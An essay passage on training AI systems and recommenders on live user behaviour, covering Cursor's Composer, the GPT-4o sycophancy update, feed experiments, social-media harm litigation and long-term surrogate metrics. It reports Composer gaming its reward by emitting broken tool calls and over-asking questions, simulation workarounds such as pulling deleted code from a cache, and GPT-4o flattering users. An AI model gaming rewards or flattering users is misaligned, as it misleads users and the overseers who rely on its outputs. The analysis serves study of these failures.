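The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

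Like MSN's contextual bandit, this system passes all four tests for a counterexample. It is also nearly a bandit, because almost all of the reward for a suggestion arrives within seconds.

### A coding agent trained while people use it

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can take a much wider range of actions. A user describes a task, and Composer reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. In March 2026 Cursor described how it trains Composer on live use.

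Composer had learned mainly from simulated programming tasks. These work well because a simulated computer behaves much like a real one. But the simulation also needs a user who gives instructions, loses patience and changes their mind. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call this user the hardest part to model. An artificial user would introduce errors of its own, so Cursor trains on real users. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described the same problem, the lack of a good simulator.

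Each round has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from people's work with the current version.
2. Its software turns their responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of automated tests, including CursorBench, the company's own collection of programming tasks.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, and the next round begins.

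A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The fourth step is a form of safe exploration because it stops some bad versions before they reach users. Like guardrail metrics, it detects only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

Cursor found in A/B tests on Composer 1.5 that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. An edit that stays is better evidence of useful work than a suggestion accepted with one keystroke, because the programmer has had time to run the code and delete it. It's still a proxy, since code can also stay because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

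Composer is harder to reconcile with the restricted form of the claim than any news feed is, because it is an agent that acts over many steps, with tools that can change or delete somebody's work. Cursor trained it on live users in the same year that OpenAI cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. Composer is still limited evidence against the claim, because a programmer directs and oversees its work, and the live stage refines a model that learned most of its skill in simulation. Cursor is also using more simulated practice. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026).

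Composer still gets feedback quickly, usually within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before a person looks at the result. Users would then respond less often, but each response would be about a finished piece of work.

### Whether users expose reward hacks

Live training produced two reward hacks in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the instructions by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and Composer would succeed at a hard task 20% of the time. A real attempt then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken tool call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls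 as failures. The Tab model also scores 0 when it shows nothing, but in that case Cursor wanted the model to hold back.

The second hack was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, but Composer wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. It began to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, since requests can be ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many. If this had continued, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

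Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because a mistake anywhere from data collection to reward calculation can become a loophole. But they also argue that live users make hacks harder to get away with. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" because people trying to get work done will object to it, whereas a model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score.

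They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This part of their argument is true by definition, but it applies only to a reward that can't be hacked.

The rest depends on users noticing the hack, minding it, and reacting in a way that affects the reward or alerts an engineer. Programmers probably notice broken tool calls, but Cursor's software discarded those examples, so any annoyance had no effect on training. Engineers caught the needless questions by monitoring the rate of edits, much as Kuaishou's engineers found the fall in views of new videos by counting those views. The same kind of monitoring works without users. In simulated training tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features removed from a program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to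 reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

The view is most plausible for programming, where a user can run the code and see that it fails. It is less plausible where users enjoy the hack. The Meta chatbot that said goodbye too often also got the most hearts, so a company that judged only by hearts would have released that version.

### The GPT-4o update

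In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of merit. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with many reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal,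 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Managers launched the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

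The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives more detail about the A/B tests. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users excessively, but the company released it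 anyway.

User behaviour therefore influenced the update twice. Thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward during training, and then users' preferences and return visits helped decide which candidate to release. The second influence is much coarser. Choosing one of four finalists, for example, gives only two bits of information, while a reward can draw on a vast number of separate ratings. But users also get everything else that sets the chosen candidate apart, including traits that nobody measured.

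In his debate with Christiano, Ngo found it reassuring that developers could check a system with measurements it had never trained on. OpenAI's A/B tests counted thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured what the model had been trained on. A model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings could be expected to do well on these tests. The testers, whose impressions were a more independent check, did notice the problem.

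The episode also gives Cursor's view some support. Once everyone had HH, users complained loudly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. When one user mockingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. But the fault was exposed because people wrote about it in public and employees read what they wrote. Ratings and return visits in the A/B test had favoured HH. Public complaints also don't show how much sycophancy remains. OpenAI restored a version from late March, one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

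The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. The newspaper reports that OpenAI's teams found one cause, too much weight in training on exchanges that users had liked, while the company's review describes several changes acting together. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would mean basing the reward on a longer period. After its fuller review, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

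### How OpenAI has used engagement data since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says it still pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning is probably a better proxy for usefulness than minutes spent, since somebody who gets a quick answer may leave at once and come back the next day. But HH had also done well on daily return, so the measure doesn't distinguish a useful chatbot from a flattering one.

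Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click ratings from users rather than professional evaluators, the kind of data that had contributed to the sycophantic update. According to the article, Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. OpenAI's internal figures had shown that the approach significantly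 increased the number of daily users.

The commercial pressure continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites reporting that ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that subscribers were still leaving at a troublesome rate.

Managers can pursue a goal for daily users through advertising or new features, without training a model on return visits. Return visits would also be a difficult reward to use. Han and colleagues list a return the next day among the signals a developer could use, but they warn that retention is much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than hearts are. Public evidence establishes that OpenAI has trained on ratings and has used return rates to compare versions, but not that it has trained a model directly on return rates.

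More recent announcements don't explain how user feedback was used. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which introduced a March update to ChatGPT's most-used model, promises smoother conversations with fewer unnecessary caveats and describes the changes as directly reflecting user feedback. OpenAI could have trained the model with a reward based on millions of ratings, or designers could have read complaints and rewritten the model's instructions.

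## When a mistake is cheap, and for whom

Platforms can learn from live users largely because most of their mistakes cost so little. A programmer dismisses a bad code suggestion in a second, and a viewer swipes past a dull video. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusion, as GPT-4o may have done, costs that person far more. "Cheap" covers at least five conditions, and an error can meet some of them and fail the others:

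1. *Small harm.* One error does little damage to the person it affects.
2. *Reversibility.* The damage ends when the error ends, or somebody can repair it.
3. *Independence.* Errors happen separately, so they don't all arrive at once.
4. *Quick detection.* Whoever runs the system finds out in time to stop.
5. *Cost to the operator.* The loss falls on whoever decides whether to carry on.

The online shop's faulty checkout page meets all of these except independence, because every visitor who gets the page gets the same fault. Testing it on a few visitors first limits the damage. A robot helicopter crash does serious and permanent damage, but the owner notices immediately and pays for the helicopter. But when a feed keeps some teenagers awake at night, the platform's sales figures don't show the lost sleep as a loss, and may even rise because of it.

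### A simple sum

The usual way to decide whether trial and error is worthwhile is to estimate

expected cost = N × p × c

and compare it with the value of what the operator learns. N is the number of trials, p is the chance that a trial does harm, and c is the cost of one harm. For clicks lost to exploration, the sum works well, because costs and gains are in the same units and go to the same company.

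Suppose a platform with 400 million users tests a new feed ranking on a million of them. The ranking gives 1 person in 100,000 a spell of depression, which costs that person $10,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The test is therefore expected to cause 10 such cases, at a total cost of $100,000, or 10 cents per person tested. The platform learns that the ranking raises advertising revenue by 50 cents per user per year, or $200 million a year if everyone gets it, so the test appears to be worth far more than it costs.

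The platform launches the ranking, and the same small risk now harms 4,000 people at a cost of $40 million. The gain, $200 million, is still five times the cost. But the platform receives the gain and the 4,000 people bear the cost, so unless somebody makes the platform pay, c is zero in its own calculation.

The average also doesn't show how the harms are distributed. If each user runs a separate risk of 1 in 100,000, the number harmed will almost certainly be between 3,800 and 4,200. But the same average could come from a 99% chance that the ranking harms nobody and a 1% chance that it harms 1 user in 1,000, which is 400,000 people. A mistake in a single ranking policy takes effect everywhere on the same day, whereas if a hundred newspapers each have their own editor, one editor's bad judgement reaches only that paper's readers.

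A staged rollout protects users only if the test can detect the harm, and here the harm is too rare to detect. Suppose 1% of users would have had a spell of depression during the test anyway. By the sample-size rule for A/B tests, detecting one extra case per 100,000 users takes about 1.6 billion people per group, four times the platform's membership, even if the platform knows every user's state of health. Kuaishou can detect a 0.1% change in the time people spend in its app. Because such tests reliably detect gains in engagement but miss rare injuries, a company that launches fifty changes, each doing this much harm, could injure 200,000 people without detecting it in any test.

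### Facebook's emotion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional tone of feeds for a week in an experiment on 689,003 people. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. For one group, Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts, each with a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For another group, it did the same with negative posts. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random.

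People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Kramer later put the difference at about one emotional word per thousand, and the largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. According to the paper, even smaller effects would alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's scale.

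Random assignment makes this good evidence that the feed changed what people wrote that week, but it is weak evidence for or against harm. Someone who writes fewer cheerful words may feel worse, or may just be holding back good news because their friends seem gloomy. Nobody followed up with the participants, and a handful of people becoming seriously unwell would barely change an average over hundreds of thousands.

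The public dispute was mostly about consent. According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. Critics replied that people can't consent to an experiment they haven't heard of and have no way to decline. The journal, PNAS, then published an expression of concern, in which it acknowledged that US federal rules on human research don't bind a private company but said Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

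Facebook's defenders reasonably answered that the company was constantly changing its ranking without asking anyone, so the realistic alternative to an experiment was an untested ranking for everybody. Michelle Meyer and colleagues later studied objections to experiments in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often disapproved of a randomised comparison between two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. This is a good defence of experiments compared with ordinary product changes, but it is not evidence that those changes are harmless, and users have hardly any more say over them.

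### What ranking does to political feeling

Engagement ranking seems to show people more hostile material than they would otherwise see. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected about ten tweets from the top of each participant's ranked feed and about ten that a chronological feed would have shown. The 806 participants then rated both sets.

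Of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46%, compared with 38%. Participants reported that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. Ranking by what users said they wanted would have reduced the anger but might have strengthened echo chambers, because people gave lower ratings to tweets from the other side.

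The audit compared immediate reactions to individual tweets, so it couldn't show whether months of such tweets change people. The best-known experiments on that question found little change. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting users, and published the first results in 2023. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, and gave a random subset a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. In a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and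 found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

These large, careful experiments count against the idea that a feed quickly transforms its users' politics. They are weaker evidence about what a platform does to a society over a decade. Most participants had already used a ranked feed for years. Other users still had one, so politicians and publishers had as much reason as before to write for the algorithm. Facebook had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one.

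A later experiment moved only hostile posts and did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues worked without the cooperation of X, formerly Twitter. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 consenting volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The average American's feelings had shifted by roughly that much over three years. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would have grown or faded.

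*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) bears most directly on reversibility. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people towards conservative positions on several issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but switching the other way did not produce a comparable shift in the opposite direction. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the users switched to the chronological feed.

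People who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may differ from those who hadn't, so the result calls for some caution. But it could explain why Meta's users changed so little when they left the ranked feed. It also weakens the common assumption about live testing that a company can undo a bad change by restoring the old version, because the people who used the new version may have changed in the meantime.

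### Small averages and wellbeing

None of those political experiments measured depression or lost sleep over a long period. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues came closer in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They paid people to stay off one platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election and compared them with people who stayed off for only the first week. Staying off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram by 0.041.

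A difference of that size is barely noticeable for one person, but it may matter a good deal across a platform. Suppose distress among 400 million users follows a bell curve, and the most distressed 5% need professional help. Shifting the whole curve by 0.06 standard deviations raises the share who need help to about 5.65%, or 2.6 million more people. This assumes that everyone shifts equally, which is unlikely. The experiment also measured the effect of using Facebook at all in the run-up to an election, not the effect of its ranking. Still, the example shows that a platform can accurately describe the average effect as tiny while the number of people affected is very large.

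The longest of these experiments lasted three months, and all of them studied people who had agreed to take part. Few parents of a struggling 12-year-old would be asked to give that consent. Evidence about years of use in childhood has to come from weaker sources, such as surveys and companies' own records. Much of what the public knows about those records was revealed in court.

### Juries and settlements in the United States

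In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively as a child. Half was compensation and half punitive damages, and Meta's share was 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers challenged the products' design instead, including autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll. Jurors had to ignore the content Kaley saw.

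They also didn't have to decide that social media caused Kaley's depression. It was enough that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*). Both companies dispute this. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. It maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google argues that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site, and that according to its records, Kaley averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, the section with infinite scroll. The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

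A verdict in one woman's case is poor evidence of how often such designs do harm. Kaley's was a test case, intended to guide about 2,000 other lawsuits, but several of the next ones ended before a jury could hear them. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all settled the first federal case from a school district in May, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. In July a Florida teenager dropped a claim against Meta days before trial, after the other three companies had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). The second Los Angeles test trial reached jury selection, but Meta settled at the end of October (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*) and Snap settled a few days later (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The next federal trial over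 a school district's claims, brought by Tucson, is due in January 2027.

New Mexico's case against Meta produced a larger penalty and more evidence. In March, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety. It counted 75,000 violations, based on how many under-18s had used the platform without proper information about its risks or would have stayed away if they had known. At $5,000 each, these came to $375 million. Tech Policy Press reports that after a second phase, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, the judge ordered a further $567 million for a fund to reduce the harm. The judge also ordered warnings, restrictions on chatbots and a limit for under-18s of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. According to PBS, these changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal.

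The August judgment from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), quotes several of Meta's internal documents. According to one, a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it late at night, when it was likely to displace sleep. Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. If the 18.3% applied to them, it would mean roughly 36,000 teenagers. That rate is far higher than 1 in 100,000, though it counts patterns of behaviour, not injuries, and the court accepted that genes, family, neighbourhood and much else affect mental health.

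Another of the court's findings suggests that a recommender's worst possible error can be serious. Instagram recommends accounts as well as videos, and its algorithms offered more children's accounts to adults who had engaged with such accounts before. An internal document from June 2019 reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The worst thing such a system can do with a single recommendation is introduce a child to a predator, and correcting the ranking cannot undo any abuse that follows.

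### The $17 billion settlement

In August 2026, days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 52 attorneys general from US states and territories for up to $17.1 billion. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s. Meta (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reports that this total includes a separate agreement with Texas. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

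The money is spread over ten years, and Meta will pay about 30% of it only if its competitors accept similar terms. Subject to court approval, the settlement also changes Facebook and Instagram for under-18s:

- a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours, apart from direct messages and safety alerts
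- prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- hidden "like" counts by default
- the option to turn off autoplay and to choose a feed that the recommender doesn't personalise

Meta's teen social media settlement leaves infinite scroll in place. An independent auditor will get access to Meta's internal data and documents, and Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds. But Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. They also quote Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute, who expects the reports to stay confidential, so the public probably won't see the data. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, which could eventually provide some of the long-term evidence that experiments lack.

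Making the apps safer will have some drawbacks for users. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, Greene (2026) objects that Meta will have to estimate every user's age, including adults', and that teenagers can loosen the restrictions only through their parents, who will receive a lot of information about their children's online lives. These are serious objections. A teenager with hostile or violent parents, for example, could be worse off.

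### The European Commission's findings

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest services to assess the systemic risks their design creates and take effective steps to reduce them. European regulators can enforce this without showing that a platform harmed a particular person. The European Commission has issued several preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta failed to meet these requirements. These are formal accusations, which a company can answer before any final decision.

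The Commission began in February 2026 with TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. It found that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

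In July the Commission made a similar accusation against Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The maximum fine is about $12 billion, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta can reply before the Commission decides, and in the United States it has denied that its products are addictive by design. The Commission also issued findings in July on TikTok's protection of minors.

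The finding of 6 November is the most relevant to minor mistakes, because it concerns harm that no single recommendation causes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more and more of them. Each video may be within TikTok's rules. A bandit or recommender that scores each impression separately would count each one as a success, because the person kept watching.

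TikTok acknowledges this risk in its assessment for the EU, and uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) finds a gap in TikTok's evidence that these models work. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on the number of videos it has removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models deal with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether a lonely teenager still gets five sad videos in a row. A guardrail metric for this harm would have to count such sequences and measure whether the models shorten them.

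### Does liability change the sum?

Liability makes c greater than zero in the platform's own calculation, but it is less clear whether c is high enough to change a decision. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award is about eleven minutes of revenue. The settlement is much larger, and Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for it in one quarter. Still, the guaranteed $12 billion comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of 2025 revenue. Kuaishou's personalised adverts raised advertising revenue by 1.87%, and a gain of that size would bring Meta nearly $4 billion a year.

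A fixed sum for past conduct doesn't increase if the next ranking change harms more people, so by itself it gives a company no reason to test that change more carefully, whereas a penalty for each person harmed does. At New Mexico's rate of $5,000 per person, the platform in the earlier example would owe $20 million for the 4,000 people it harmed, only a tenth of the $200 million it gains in a year. The penalty would have to exceed $50,000 per person to make the launch unprofitable, even if every victim were paid. Most wouldn't be, because someone who becomes depressed has no way of knowing that a ranking change contributed. Fear of future lawsuits, bad publicity and new laws may well influence managers more than any of these sums.

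Liability could also make harms harder to detect. The most damaging evidence in New Mexico came from Meta's own research, and a company that had never counted its late-night teenage users would have had no presentation about them to disclose. Lawyers may reasonably advise other companies not to do such research. Duties to measure harm, such as those in the Digital Services Act, and auditors with access to raw data both counter that incentive.

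So far the visible changes limit teenagers' time on the optimised feed more than they limit the optimisation. Meta's announced terms don't stop it from running A/B tests or training its recommenders on engagement, including during a teenager's permitted two hours. The daily limit does change the incentive a little, because Meta can no longer gain a third hour of a 15-year-old's viewing through better ranking unless a parent has lifted the limit. Teenagers who choose the feed without personalisation also avoid much of the recommender's influence. The time limit and night-time block don't apply to adults, who make up most of Instagram's users in New Mexico.

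## How far into the future platforms can optimise

The harms in the court cases built up over months or years, but most of the rewards described so far arrive within a day. MSN's bandit waited ten minutes for a click, and YouTube's policy added up viewing over 4 to 10 hours. Platforms have a commercial reason to look further ahead, since someone who stays for five years is worth more to them than someone who watches one extra video tonight. Their progress tests Ngo's obstacle, the idea that real consequences arrive too slowly to train on.

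### Why distant outcomes are hard to learn from

If a video site trains its policy on whether people still subscribe a year later, and the policy updates every day, it will have changed 365 times before the first result arrives, so that result comes from a policy the site no longer uses.

A late result is also hard to trace to particular actions, because so many came before it. Suppose someone sees 100 recommended videos a day and stops using the app after a week. The app's operator gets one result for 700 recommendations and can't tell from it which of them, if any, drove the person away. They may have left because they had exams. Working out which actions contributed to a result is called *credit assignment*.

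Noise makes long-term effects harder to measure. Suppose a better choice of clip makes people watch it for 2 seconds longer on average, and playing times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Detecting the difference from playing times for that clip alone takes 16 × 20² / 2², or 1,600 viewers per group, by the sample-size rule for A/B tests. If the site records only the total for a session of 100 clips, that total includes the variation from all 100. Detecting the same 2-second difference then takes 160,000 viewers per group, assuming the clips vary independently.

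Effects on retention also tend to be tiny. Suppose 95% of an app's users come back each week, and a new ranking raises that by a relative 0.02%, to 95.019%. The variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the difference to detect, δ, is 0.00019. The test therefore needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00019², or about 21 million users per group.

Such a small gain is worth having because it compounds. The share of users who leave each week falls from 5% to 4.981%. If new users keep arriving at the same rate, the total number of users rises over a period of months and settles about 0.38% higher, which is 1.5 million more users for an app with 400 million.

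A short test may also capture only part of the effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants said that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If weekly retention followed the same curve, a two-week test would measure about 28% of the final effect. Detecting an effect that small would take 13 times as many people as detecting the full effect, or about 276 million per group.

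### Predicting the long run from a short test

Companies mostly run short tests and extrapolate from a *surrogate*, a short-term measurement that stands in for the long-term outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early reading of the same metric, such as the number of daily users after a week in place of the number after six months. The workshop's participants found it hard to improve on this. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

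Two months is still not very long, and there are important exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook switched off parts of its ranking formula that penalised clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube, by contrast, lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken that of a comparison group. In both cases, a company that relied on the early results would have chosen the worse content.

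The participants regarded such reversals as rare, but they are more common when a change affects the quality of content, where users have the most at stake. Companies also soon end tests that are clearly going badly, so they have less evidence about the long-term effects of bad changes than of good ones.

A more elaborate method combines several short-term measurements into one prediction. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define it as

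μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

Here Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of short-term measurements, and X is what the researchers knew about each person before the test. They estimate μ from older records that include Y, then calculate it for everyone in the new test. The predicted long-term effect is the average μ in the treatment group minus the average μ in the control group.

Suppose that in old records, the share of people still subscribed after a year is 4 percentage points higher for each extra day they visited in their first week, and 1 point higher for each video they saved. A new ranking adds an average of 0.05 visiting days and 0.1 saved videos per person. The index predicts that the share still subscribed after a year will rise by 0.05 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 percentage points, and the site has this estimate in a week.

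The key assumption, called *surrogacy*, is that the whole effect passes through the short-term measurements. Once researchers know a person's S and X, knowing which version that person received must not help them predict Y. The assumption fails if the new ranking slowly makes people distrust the site without changing what they do in the first week. Researchers can't detect this failure from the data, because the old records don't include the new ranking and the new test doesn't yet include the outcome. The method also assumes that the relationship in the old records still holds.

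Hidden differences between people can also bias the index. Someone with more free time visits more this week and is also more likely to be around next year, so the index overstates the value of visits. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how this can make the predicted effect too large. A change might even raise engagement now and lower retention later, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

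The method's record is mixed. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job training programme in Riverside, California, and found that employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters predicted the effect over nine years well. The standard error for the effect on employment was also 35% smaller than in an estimate based on the long-term results themselves. But *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the real results of nine long trials in development economics and found that the estimates tended to be too low. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, methods based on ordinary usage records sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

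Companies can also train a policy on a surrogate index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a policy trained to raise predicted revenue over 18 months. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, so the prediction added information that early revenue lacked. The surrogate policy also did about as well as one trained on the true 18-month revenue, although this comparison had little statistical power.

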